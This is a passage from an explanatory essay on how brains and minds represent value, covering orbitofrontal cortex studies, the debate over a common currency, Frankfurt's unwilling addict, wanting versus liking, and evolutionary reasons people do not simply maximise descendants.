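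But in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex affected how 12 rats chose between blackcurrant and lemon water. When it was silenced during the two seconds in which the rats looked at the options, they were less likely to choose the larger drink, and their preferences between the flavours changed. When the task offered no choice, the rats still responded faster to the cue for a larger drink, so they could evidently see the cues and remember what they meant.

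Gore and colleagues also silenced only the connection from this region to part of the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions. The rats again got worse at choosing the larger drink but kept their flavour preferences, much as the monkeys had under weak current. Unlike in the monkeys, most of the activity in these rats was related to position, such as how much was offered on the left and which side the rat chose.

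Mice also chose badly without a working orbitofrontal cortex. In an experiment that Ballesta and colleagues describe, the mice fell back on habits such as always licking on the same side or choosing the same juice as last time.

It isn't clear why the rat experiments gave different results. They used different tasks and silenced somewhat different parts of the region. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that the region is not needed for simple choices between things whose value the animal has experienced directly. That fits the rats choosing pellets, but the rats choosing flavoured water had plenty of experience too. Gardner and colleagues favour another possibility, that several overlapping circuits can make these choices and others take over when one is silenced. The region could then do what the monkey recordings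 suggest without being indispensable.

### Patients who could not choose a restaurant

In people, the evidence comes mainly from damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that includes the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) begins with two patients. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman, survived an iron rod that shot through the front of his skull. Afterwards he refused to part with a few river pebbles for 1,000 dollars, though his memory was intact. The other patient, EVR, could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant. He discussed each one's menu, seating and management, drove round to see how busy they were, and still could not decide.

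Their dealings with other people also changed. Gage became profane and showed little respect for his companions. EVR put all his savings into a business with a man their former employer had fired. He did this despite warnings from his family and friends, and he went bankrupt.

An extended version of the common currency theory, in which the same neurons represent the value of both juice and human company, would predict that the same patient has problems with both restaurants and people. The rival view is that separate neurons represent the value of social things. These patients' problems fit either view, because their brain damage could easily destroy two neighbouring groups of neurons at once.

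Studies of larger groups of patients show milder effects than these stories suggest. According to Messimeris and colleagues, patients with this damage still enjoy winning money. When they are offered the same choice repeatedly, their answers vary more than other people's, and some studies have found circular preferences. But the effects are small, and one analysis found that their preferences were variable but still basically transitive. If this area held the brain's only scale of value, losing it should have done more harm.

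The patients have more consistent trouble when values change. When a picture stops bringing a reward, they are slow to adjust. After eating their fill of one food, they keep choosing the picture that stands for it. The sodium-depleted rats, by contrast, changed what they sought as soon as their need changed. So this part of the brain may do more updating of values than storing of them.

### Could an animal choose without scores?

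In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain may not represent value, in the sense of a common currency that it uses to choose. Part of their argument is that economists infer what a person values from the person's choices. If those choices are consistent, economists can always describe them as if the person were maximising some quantity, whatever is going on in the person's head. So even when a neuron's activity follows a value that the experimenter calculated from a monkey's choices, the brain may not be using that value to choose.

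Hayden and Niv suggest that animals could learn directly what to do in each situation. A monkey might learn to take B whenever it is offered at least four drops of B against one drop of A, and to take A otherwise. Its choices would look as if it valued a drop of A at between three and four drops of B, although it had never put a value on either.

This is a good objection to reading too much into the recordings, but values are still part of the explanation. A monkey that learns a rule from experience has to find some results better than others, so it evaluates them when it learns rather than when it chooses. Learned rules also don't easily explain the salt lever result, since the rats changed what they did before they had a chance to learn a new rule. Transitive choices are another difficulty. Gardner and colleagues' rats chose transitively across different pairs of pellets, which follows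 naturally if each flavour has a stable value. A separate rule for each pair could produce the same pattern only if the rules happened to agree.

The opposite difficulty is that the brain seems to contain too many value signals. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that researchers have found them even in the part of the brain that first processes sight. In some places they may direct attention or movement towards valuable things. Stott and Redish also suggest that the brain has several decision systems, each with its own way of calculating value. In both monkeys and rats, signals related to value appeared in the lower part of the striatum before they appeared in the frontal cortex, which is strange if the cortex calculates value for the rest of the brain. If the signals can rank the same two options differently, something other than a common scale has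 to determine the choice.

Researchers still dispute what the orbitofrontal cortex contributes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) reviews the two leading theories. Value theory holds that the region represents what the options are worth. Task-state theory holds that it represents where the animal is in a task and what leads to what. In Barack's example, a pedestrian stands on the south side of a street. Crossing leads to the north side with a probability of 0.6 and to hospital with a probability of 0.4, while waiting leads back to the south side. This map of states and probabilities doesn't include how bad hospital is. Task-state theory therefore places the region in step 3 of Pugh's system, the projection of outcomes, while value theory places it in step 4.

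Neurons in the region respond to the rule currently in force in a task, which is easier to explain if they represent the task. Monkeys with damage to the region can also still learn which objects bring food, and they remember what they learned before the damage. This is surprising if the brain holds its values there. Padoa-Schioppa replies that value in choice differs from value in learning, and that his monkeys had finished learning. He may be right, but that makes the recordings less useful to Pugh, whose theory needs the same values to guide both choice and learning.

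Task-state theory does not easily explain the results of another experiment. Monkeys had to pick items from one set four times in a row to earn a reward, then pick an item from another set, and nothing on the screen showed them which stage they had reached. Monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well as healthy ones, so they must have kept track of the stage in some other part of the brain.

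Barack describes a partial compromise, in which the region sets or updates the values of the states in the map. This would explain why the animals and patients keep choosing a food they have had enough of. Many supporters of task-state theory already accept that the region deals with value, among other things, so the two sides disagree less than the names of their theories suggest.

### Good teachers and good researchers

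Even if the brain has a common scale for juices, it may not have one for everything. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, think no universal scale exists, even for ordinary decisions about jobs and flats. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite their work) of 62 and a teaching rating from students of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7.

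We can easily say which of two academics is the better researcher and which is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown say there is no answer to whether a lead of 22 in one outweighs a lead of 3 in the other, because both numbers don't measure some further quantity, such as "academic quality". They call research and teaching covering values, the respects in which we compare things. A person's goals or present state may determine which covering value applies.

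Without a common scale, a chooser can still use rankings, but rankings have a known weakness. Suppose the university compares three candidates two at a time and prefers whichever is better on most criteria.

| | Research | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ben | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Carla | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose a university is hiring and prefers whichever of two candidates is better on more criteria. Ann beats Ben on research and teaching, Ben beats Carla on research and administration, and Carla beats Ann on teaching and administration. Whoever gets the job, the university would have preferred someone else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining separate rankings of three or more options can always avoid this problem while meeting a few modest conditions, one being that no single ranking may dictate the result. Arrow was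 thinking of voters, but Walasek and Brown apply his theorem to the criteria one person uses to choose, and argue that this is why people's choices are often inconsistent.

A common scale with some random error would also produce inconsistent choices. Error should make people waver between options of similar value, while rankings can make them consistently choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The choices of the monkeys, rats and patients mostly fit random error. But juices and pellets are all food or drink, and Walasek and Brown would expect them to share a covering value, so experiments with juice can't settle which explanation holds for job candidates.

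Philosophers have a test that may do better. If two options are exactly equal, a slight improvement to one should make it the winner. A monkey that is indifferent between one drop of A and three of B will usually choose four drops of B over one of A. But someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and a musician would probably still be undecided if the lawyer's pay rose by 100 pounds a year. So it seems that the two careers were not equal and that neither was better. The test isn't decisive, since a person who was very unsure of each career's value would also stay undecided after the raise.

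If some options really have no ranking, a person's values form a partial ordering, meaning that only some pairs of options are ranked. Evolved moral intuitions plausibly work like this. We have a clear intuition that killing everyone would be terrible, and most people feel strongly that incest is wrong, but intuition offers little guidance on matters far from anything our ancestors faced. Selection could favour a ranking only if our ancestors had to make the choice often enough for it to matter.

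A partial ordering allows many scales. If kindness and honesty both rank above cruelty but not above or below each other, then scoring kindness 2, honesty 1 and cruelty 0 respects the ordering, and so does swapping the scores for kindness and honesty. An observer who chose a single scale would be adding information that the person's values do not contain.

### Pugh without a common currency

Much of Pugh's system does not need a common currency. An animal can think of several actions and project their outcomes regardless of how it then compares them, and the salt-lever experiment is good evidence that rats do something like this. Pain, hunger and shame can also be built-in values without a common currency, because each can count for or against an outcome without being measured on the same scale as the others.

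The monkey recordings and the transitive choices of rats make it likely that brains score at least similar goods, such as juices, on a shared scale. Bodily needs may share one too, since running short of salt and running short of water threaten the same body. Keramati and Gutkin assumed this in their model of salt appetite, which combined several needs into a single distance from the body's best state.

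Pugh would lose the guarantee that adding everything up always yields a best action. Some other process would have to decide between, say, hunger and shame. The most urgent need might take over, or the situation might determine which covering value applies. Either could work well enough for an animal to survive, though its choices would be somewhat inconsistent.

Pugh's account of learned values would also need changing. Point values for chess pieces work because every piece matters for the same thing, checkmate. If people have several ultimate values with no fixed exchange rate between them, a moral principle can't be a short cut to the highest total, because there is no total. It might instead rule out some actions before any weighing begins. Many people would refuse to torture a stranger for any sum of money. They may do so without ever scoring torture, whereas Pugh's theory requires them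 to give it a very large negative score.

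## The unwilling addict, who is driven to what he does not value

Pugh's system always carries out the action with the highest score. If the scores are a person's values, nobody can knowingly do what they value less, yet addicts often seem to. A man may be convinced that he will lose his job and his family if he takes another dose, and that nothing about the drug makes up for this, and still take it. If he is right about what he values, something other than his values must be driving him.

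The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this case its standard form in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982). He imagines two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered whether he wants the craving to move him to act. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, and he may also have a conflicting desire not to take it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

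Frankfurt explains the difference in terms of desires about desires. Both men may want the drug and also want to abstain, but only the unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, which is more than wanting to have a desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin to understand his patients, while making sure he could never act on it. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to abstain. According to Frankfurt, this makes that desire more truly his own, and so he can say that the craving moves him against his will, although the craving is his too.

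### Desiring to desire

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1989) used similar ideas to define valuing. Roughly, he held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, he said, is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire his high and wish that he didn't. He may also have no desire for sobriety and wish that he did. On this account he values sobriety but not the high.

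The proposal should appeal to anyone who thinks that values are drives, because it defines valuing in terms of desire. Frankfurt's doctor is a difficult case for it, because he wants to desire heroin but does not value it. Lewis could exclude him by requiring that people want the desire for its own sake, since the doctor wants it only to help his patients.

Watson's 1975 objection to Frankfurt is harder to answer, and it applies to Lewis as well. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. An addict could want to be rid of his craving, also want to keep it, and not care which of these wishes prevailed. He would then be a wanton about his second-order desires, and a third order would raise the same problem. Frankfurt had replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. Watson thought this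 was arbitrary unless what mattered was the commitment itself, not the order of the desire. But then a person can commit himself directly to staying sober, without thinking about his desires at all.

Watson's view comes from Plato. To value something is to judge it good, and that judgement itself makes a person want it. Hume, by contrast, thought that people use reason to discover facts and work out means, while the passions supply the ends. In terms of Pugh's system, Hume thought we use reason to project the outcomes, but that something else assigns them numerical values. Plato thought we use reason to assign the values too, and that the appetites are a separate source of motivation that can move a person regardless of those values. "What he most wants" can therefore mean the thing he ranks highest or the thing he is most strongly driven towards.

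One of Watson's examples is a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. The player sees nothing in favour of injuring his opponent, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks celibacy will make for a better life but regards the lack of sex as a loss. The other believes his sexual urges are the work of the devil and sees no loss in resisting them. Both men desire sex, but only the first values it. Watson accepts that cases like the second may be rare. More often people see some good in what they desire, but the desire is out of proportion to that good.

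Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and aims that the person, when calm and honest with himself, would describe as making up a good life. He admits that few people have a coherent set, and that values must considerably influence behaviour, because we would doubt that someone held a value he never felt inclined to act on. So valuing involves wanting, and it differs from other wanting in where the want comes from. Watson's examples make it plausible that wants have more than one source, but they don't show how any of these sources works.

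### Wanting without liking

There is good evidence that the pull of a reward can separate from the pleasure it gives, so the unwilling addict may not be taking the drug for pleasure. If he were, his conflict would be an ordinary one between a pleasant evening and a better life, since pleasure is a built-in value if anything is. Berridge calls the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". He measures liking in rats by their facial reactions to tastes, such as the licking that salt produced in rats depleted of sodium.

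Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, explain why scientists once thought dopamine was the source of pleasure. Amphetamine and nicotine stimulate its production, cocaine slows its reabsorption, and opiates reduce a substance that suppresses its release. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should not enjoy sugar. In experiments published in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons, and some rats lost about 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. These rats would not eat and had to be fed through a tube. But when sugar water touched their tongues, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did.

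Raising dopamine increases pursuit but, again, has little effect on pleasure. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues tested mice with a genetic change that left about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual between their neurons. The mice ran more directly to a sweet reward and stopped less often on the way, but showed no more signs of liking it than ordinary mice did. Results in people are similar. Holton and Berridge report that people with too little dopamine, because of Parkinson's disease or a drug, give sugar normal ratings for pleasantness, and that raising dopamine doesn't raise people's ratings of pleasure.

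Liking seems to depend on much smaller parts of the brain. Berridge describes several "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Opioids injected into a hotspot can double or triple a rat's liking reactions to a sweet taste. Opioids injected just outside it, or dopamine released inside it, can increase wanting without increasing liking. These results rule out the simple idea that dopamine is pleasure, though the reactions measure only the pleasure of a taste, and the rush from heroin may work differently.

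Wanting also comes and goes with cues. In another experiment that Berridge reviews, rats learned to work for a reward and separately learned that a sound signaled it. When researchers later tested them without any reward, the sound triggered short bursts of effort. Injecting amphetamine into the accumbens made these bursts much larger, but the drug did not increase effort between sounds or after a sound that had never signaled the reward. Dopamine stayed high for an hour, yet each burst faded within a minute or so after the sound ended. If people work similarly, an addict may sincerely resolve in the morning to stay sober and be overcome when he passes a familiar bar at night.

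Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this separation. They proposed that in vulnerable people, repeated use of a drug makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues. This sensitisation can persist long after the last dose. Meanwhile, the body becomes tolerant of the drug and the pleasure fades, so the addict wants the drug more while liking it less. Just as the salt lever attracted the depleted rats at once, a drug cue can then attract him even though he expects nothing good from the drug.

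Animal evidence for sensitisation is strong. Rats that have had a series of amphetamine injections react more to later doses. In a 2001 experiment by Cindy Wyvell and Berridge, such rats also worked harder for sugar when its cue appeared, although they had no drug in them that day. The evidence in people is less clear. Nora Volkow and colleagues reported in 1997 that cocaine addicts who had stopped using released less dopamine in response to a stimulant than other people did, which is the reverse of what the theory seems to predict. Defenders of the theory reply that sensitised reactions appear mainly where people expect the drug, and that people don't expect it in a brain scanner. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

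People can pursue a drug without getting pleasure from it, whether or not the theory is right. Berridge cites a study in which cocaine addicts worked for infusions of cocaine, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low for them to feel any effect.

### Gambling on a Parkinson's drug

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the brain's dopamine receptors. Some patients then start gambling heavily, though they had little interest in it before. Others shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

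Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients taking medication for Parkinson's at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They looked for four kinds of compulsive behaviour. About 5.7 per cent had a problem with buying, 5.0 per cent with gambling, 4.3 per cent with binge eating and 3.5 per cent with sex, and some had more than one. Among patients on a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one problem, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others.

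These patients were not randomly assigned to their drugs, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the compulsions often begin after a patient starts the drug or takes more of it, and often fade when a doctor lowers the dose. This is hard to explain unless the drug helps cause them. The drug is not enough to cause them by itself, because more than four out of five patients on agonists had none of these problems.

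A patient who starts gambling while taking such a drug and is horrified by it looks much like Frankfurt's addict. His idea of a good life has not changed, but a change in brain chemistry has made one activity far more attractive. However, agonists may also affect how patients weigh losses or how well they stop themselves, and the survey cannot separate these effects from a stronger attraction to the activity. It also included no questions about what patients valued. The survey does add to the rat experiments by providing evidence that a drug acting on dopamine can bring on compulsions in people, including ones that involve no addictive substance.

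### Could he have refused?

Unlike Frankfurt's addict, who always gives in, real addicts often resist. Some researchers think this shows that they choose drugs much as people choose anything else. If so, the unwilling addict may value the drug more than he admits.

Heyman (2017) describes an old argument for the opposite view, that addicts use drugs compulsively. The argument assumes what is in dispute, that people never willingly do what they think is worse. Socrates held that nobody willingly goes towards what they believe to be bad. If he was right, addicts who relapse although they know the harm must be doing so compulsively. British clergy were already calling drunkenness a disease more than 400 years ago.

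Addicts clearly respond to incentives. William James quoted a drinker who claimed he would cross a room under constant cannon fire to reach a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge think a real alcoholic would instead go round or wait for a lull. Smokers on a plane wait until it has landed to smoke. Most addicts give up by their mid-thirties, often with little help. Pilots and anaesthetists are remarkably good at stopping when their employers have caught them using drugs and they will lose their jobs if they fail a random test.

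Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested a much smaller incentive in 1994. They gave 40 people with cocaine dependence the same counselling and chose half at random to receive vouchers as well. For the first 12 weeks, this half earned a voucher for each urine sample with no trace of cocaine. The vouchers started at 2.50 dollars and rose in value with each consecutive clean sample. Over 24 weeks, the longest unbroken period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other. Three quarters of the voucher group finished the treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the other group.

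So cocaine cravings are not irresistible, at least for many people who seek treatment. The voucher probably worked because it was certain and came soon, not because these people valued it more than their health or their families. Economists who treat addiction as a choice would agree, since they often assume that addicts give little weight to the distant future. On this view, an addict keeps taking the drug because withdrawal would be painful now and the benefits of stopping would come later.

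Holton and Berridge object that people who have got through withdrawal no longer have that reason to take the drug, and know better than anyone how bad addiction is. They should be the least likely to take it, but they are much more likely to do so than people who never started. The comparison is not entirely fair, because those who became addicted may always have liked drugs more. Still, people who go through withdrawal to quit a drug presumably wanted to be free of it, and many of them relapse after encountering a reminder of it.

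Savulescu and Foddy, in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, are more sceptical. They regard addictive desires as strong versions of ordinary appetites, and think we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. Some addicts may not. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that there are several kinds of craving. Cues set off some cravings, but people may also crave a drug for a purpose it serves or because they are attached to it, and these people might well value the drug. Other addicts say they don't value it. Flanagan, in *What is it like to be an addict*, recalls telling himself, his family and his doctors that he wanted not to use, and meaning it, but using again and again. Such testimony may be mistaken or self-serving, but we would need a reason to dismiss all of it. We can't just assume that what people do always shows what they value, because the case of the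 unwilling addict is supposed to test that claim.

The unwilling addict doesn't have to be helpless, either. A man who could have resisted for a large enough reward, but took the drug because there was no such reward, has still done what he thought worse. Holton and Berridge suggest that a craving works less like a reason that someone weighs than like an intention, which leads straight to action unless something stops it. Self-control can stop it, but this takes effort and doesn't always work. If they are right, someone can act on a craving without having given it the highest value, because he hasn't weighed it against his other options.

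### Craving as a bad forecast

In Timothy Schroeder's theory, desire remains part of the brain's reward machinery, but a craving need not be a desire. His 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* holds that what a person desires is what the brain's reward system represents as a reward, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Such a reward need not be pleasant, as long as it drives learning. Schroeder later developed the theory with Nomy Arpaly.

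One advantage of Schroeder's theory is that it separates desire from a mere tendency to act. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people would hesitate to say he desires to turn on radios, and on Schroeder's theory he doesn't, as long as his reward system doesn't treat a playing radio as a reward.

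Arpaly and Schroeder explain addiction using the two quantities behind a prediction error, the reward received and the reward expected. They link desire to the reward received. Addiction, they argue, distorts the reward expected, so the brain keeps predicting more reward than the drug delivers, and the addict acts on that mistaken prediction rather than on a desire for the drug.

In 2004, David Redish published a model of how this could happen. In ordinary learning, the expectation stops rising once it matches the reward. But cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the error signal may never disappear. Suppose the drug's real reward is 10, the error can't fall below 5 and the learning rate is 0.1. Every dose then adds at least 0.5 to the expectation. Once the expectation has reached 10, another 20 doses will take it to 20, twice the drug's real reward. Berridge would describe the change differently,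 since he thinks dopamine produces wanting and does not forecast reward.

The theory gives an attractive account of the addict who resists and fails. On this account, his love for his children is a desire in the full sense, because their happiness is a reward to him. His craving is an error in a low-level calculation, and it moves him without reflecting anything he desires.

But this works only if the drug disappoints the addict, and many addicts still find their drug very rewarding. If an addict's reward system treats heroin as a large reward, the theory implies that he desires it, however worthless he thinks it is. Desires as Schroeder defines them therefore can't be the same as values in the narrow sense, even if his theory is a good account of desire.

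Pober also thinks the theory is wrong to make people's desires depend on what their reward system would treat as a reward once they get it. He imagines Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and feels sick at the thought of them. She tries some to avoid offending her host, and loves them. The theory seems to imply that she desired frog legs all along. Pober instead identifies desire with the expectation of reward, which fits better with the way desires lead people to pursue things. On his version, the addict's inflated forecast of reward is a desire after all, so the addict acts on a desire of his own for something he does not value.

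Another problem with using the original theory to explain values by drives is that it treats a hungry child's desire for a bread roll as merely a means to keeping its blood sugar and other bodily levels steady. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this is surely not all the child wants for its own sake. The child wants the roll itself, even if the function of hunger is to keep those levels steady.

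### Resistance as one more motive

A simpler way to defend the drive view is to treat both the craving and the resistance to it as drives. The addict resists because he is ashamed of himself, fears illness and loves his children. Pugh counted shame among the built-in values, so on his theory several values conflict, and the addict takes the drug when the craving outweighs the rest.

This explains why he resists and why he gives in, but not why he regards giving in as a failure. Frankfurt's wanton could have the same fear and the same craving, and neither outcome would be a defeat for him. We could add another motive, such as a wish to be someone who doesn't use drugs, but Watson's objection to higher-order desires would apply again. The wish would be one more competing desire, and we still wouldn't know why the addict sides with it.

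Shame can also pull people towards things they do not value. Watson describes a man who was brought up to think divorce wicked. He no longer sees any reason to stay in his marriage, but he is still averse to leaving, and this makes him feel guilty. His guilt conflicts with his judgement just as the addict's craving does. So if the addict's shame expresses what he values, that can't be just because it is shame or because it favours restraint.

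The drive view explains the addict better if it treats valuing as a way of using drives. Suppose that when the addict is calm, he imagines his life with and without the drug, and reacts to both. He feels love when he thinks of his children and dread when he thinks of hospital, and concludes that the drug is not worth it. Later a cue sets off a craving that played no part in that comparison. He still believes his conclusion, but the craving moves him to take the drug. His judgement and his craving would then have different sources, as Watson says, and the judgement would still get its force from drives. The addict sides with the judgement because it reflects much more of what he cares about.

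This is only a sketch, and someone who thinks that reason can discover what is good will say that the addict's feelings are responses to reasons he already sees. His case can't settle that, but it does show that being strongly driven to do something is different from valuing it, since his stronger motive can be one he sees nothing good in.

The case also does not show that people could value things without having any drives. Watson himself points out that many of the things we value depend on appetites. Someone who never felt hungry could value food as nourishment but would not understand why people linger over dinner. Most of us also value the appetite itself, and would think we had lost something if a pill removed our hunger and tasteless capsules kept us healthy. The unwilling addict wants to be rid of his craving partly because he loves his children, and he did not reason his way into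 that love either.

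## Why people do not value having as many descendants as possible

Natural selection favoured hunger and salt appetite because they helped our ancestors leave more descendants, but people don't simply value having descendants. Someone who valued nothing else would eat only to stay fit for reproduction and would see no point in sex with contraception. If men were like this, more would apply to sperm banks than the banks could accept, because a donor can father children without having to support them. In fact few men apply, and many couples take steps to avoid having children they could afford.

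Most people want children, and some want them more than anything else. But people usually want two or three, and hardly anyone regrets not having had ten.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point to the demographic transition, in which birth rates fell as incomes rose. If people wanted descendants above all, we would expect them to have spent the extra money on raising more children.

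Parents might have small families so that each child does better and has more children of their own. But this can't explain why some couples who could afford children choose to have none.

### Adaptation-executers

The usual explanation is that individuals are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", as *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1995) describes them. Selection changes which genes are common over many generations, so it produces mechanisms that worked well on average in the past. It can't adjust a particular person's decisions as they are made. The mechanisms keep working in the same way even when their effects change. For example, a frightened hedgehog rolls into a ball, which protects it from a fox but not from a car.

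*Adaptation executors*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, applies this to taste. If our sense of taste adjusted to promote fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Salt appetite does change with need in roughly this way, presumably because wild animals have often run short of sodium. Few of our ancestors had food as rich as cheeseburgers every day for years, which may be why our taste for it doesn't adjust in the same way.

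Sterelny (2010) notes that human behavioural ecology, which studies how people's behaviour varies with their circumstances, treats people as maximising fitness. On that approach, it makes sense to ask whether rich men have more children today. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objects that adaptation is a matter of design, not of how many offspring anyone happens to have. If lightning kills one of two equally healthy deer, the survivor will have more young, but we can't infer anything from that about how either deer is built. Similarly, finding that rich men have more children today may show what selection favours now, but it can't explain why men want money.

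A more difficult objection is that executing adaptations may just be how organisms maximise fitness, as executing instructions is how a chess program plays to win. But the program's instructions include a test for checkmate, and it selects moves that lead to it. People can enjoy food or sex without any comparable test for fitness. A couple using a condom, for example, enjoy sex even though they know they won't conceive.

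### Why selection left out the test

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes mainly about the dangers of artificial intelligence, uses the history of brains to explain why evolution didn't build such a test into us.

He thinks a creature that wanted only to spread its genes is possible in principle. It would eat even if it never felt hungry, because it would know that starving would end its reproduction. It would eat fatty food only as long as it believed that fat led to descendants.

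However, such a creature would need to know a lot about genetics. It couldn't simply help whoever shared most of its genes, since by Yudkowsky's figure even chimpanzees share 95 per cent of ours. Inclusive fitness depends on shared genetic variation within a breeding population, which is why a sister counts as one half. Biologists worked out much of this only in the last century, and an ancestor who tried to maximise inclusive fitness without knowing it would have made bad mistakes.

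Rewards also evolved long before any animal could reason about what they were for. An animal can't foresee that sugar eaten in autumn will become fat, which will get it through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. But if apples taste good, it only has to work out how to get more apples. When our ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the food, sex and status that they already wanted. Yudkowsky argues that adding planning to the existing rewards was a much simpler change than replacing them all with one abstract goal. So although evolution selected only for reproductive success, it gave people many separate desires, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire".

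The argument is plausible, but Yudkowsky does not measure how hard the larger change would have been. He also suggests that a billion more years of selection might bring it about, in which case our many motives could be a stage on the way to a single one. Several economists have asked the more exact question of whether a creature that wanted only descendants would have left the most, if selection could have produced one.

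### Scores instead of fixed responses

Economists describe wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, much as Pugh's system does. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, begins by asking why selection would produce something like a utility function instead of a fixed response to each situation.

One advantage of scores over fixed responses is that an animal needs fewer of them. Suppose it has to choose between two foods at a time, and there are 100 foods. It would need 4,950 fixed responses, one for each possible pair. With scores, it needs only 100 numbers and a way to tell which of two is higher.

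The other reason is that animals face new situations. Robson describes an animal facing a machine with two levers that deliver varying amounts of food. The animal doesn't know at first which lever is better, and no fixed response is right for every machine. But if it scores each amount of food by the number of offspring that amount usually leads to, a simple learning rule will maximize its average number of offspring over a long run of trials. In *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?* (2001), Robson also shows that any rule that does equally well on every such machine must have this same way of scoring food, called a utility function, built into it.

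Judging each lever instead by the offspring it produced would work badly, because an animal has too few offspring to learn from. Suppose each child survives with a probability of 0.6 on one diet and 0.5 on another, and a mother raises five children on each. More children will survive on the better diet only about half the time. The worse diet will come out ahead about a quarter of the time, and the two will tie in the remaining cases. A built-in liking for the better diet avoids this problem, since it reflects what happened to the children of thousands of ancestors.

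### Why eating feels good

Robson's animal needs to like food because it can't learn from its own offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a similar conclusion about an animal that makes a single decision with imperfect information.

In their model, an animal finds some food and can eat it or leave it. If it eats, it has a probability *p* of surviving to reproduce, and if it doesn't, the probability is *q*. It doesn't know either figure, but it has clues, such as signs of a predator nearby, and uses them to estimate the difference *p* − *q*. Call its estimate *δ*. The animal values reproducing at 1 and failing to reproduce at 0. It may also get some pleasure *y* from eating, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore eats whenever

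*y* + *δ* > 0

If *y* is zero, the animal cares only about reproducing. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is best only if the two choices really are equal on average whenever the animal judges them to be equal. An animal that interpreted all its clues correctly would meet this condition, and would do better than one that also enjoyed eating. But an animal that makes systematic mistakes will almost never meet it, so it does better with some built-in liking or disliking.

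The proof assumes that the animal uses the same rule to interpret all its clues, however reliable each kind is. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that this is too strict, but the idea behind it is reasonable. Selection can fairly easily adjust how much people like carrots, because those whose liking leads to the best results leave more descendants. It is much harder for mutations to build a brain that knows about vitamin A. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a couple of dozen pages could set out basic grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages, and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do.

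An example shows how large a liking should be. Suppose that each food helped our ancestors by some average amount *m*, and that the food in front of someone today differs from that average with a variance of 1. The person also has an estimate *s*, based on how the food looks and on past experience, and the errors in *s* have a variance of 4. The best way to combine the two figures is to weight each by 1 divided by its variance. The weights are then 1 and ¼, or four fifths and one fifth of the total:

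best estimate = 0.8*m* + 0.2*s*

Nobody can do this calculation when choosing food, because nobody knows *m*. Suppose instead that the person trusts *s* completely but has a built-in liking of 4*m* for the food. The person then acts on 4*m* + *s*, which is five times the best estimate, and so ranks foods in the same order as the best estimate would.

| | *m* | *s* | Best estimate | 4*m* + *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
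| Roast meat | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Bitter leaves | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Meat that smells rotten | 3 | −10 | 0.4 | 2 |

Someone who relied on *s* alone would choose the leaves over the roast meat, but the liking leads the same person to choose the meat unless it smells bad enough.

The 4 in 4*m* is the ratio of the two variances, and Rayo and Robson find the same ratio in their model. If people could judge foods as accurately as the ancestral average does, the right liking would be only *m*. If their errors had a variance of 9, it would be 9*m*. So, as Rayo and Robson stress in a later version of the paper, the strength of a liking depends both on how much good the thing did and on how badly people judge that good for themselves.

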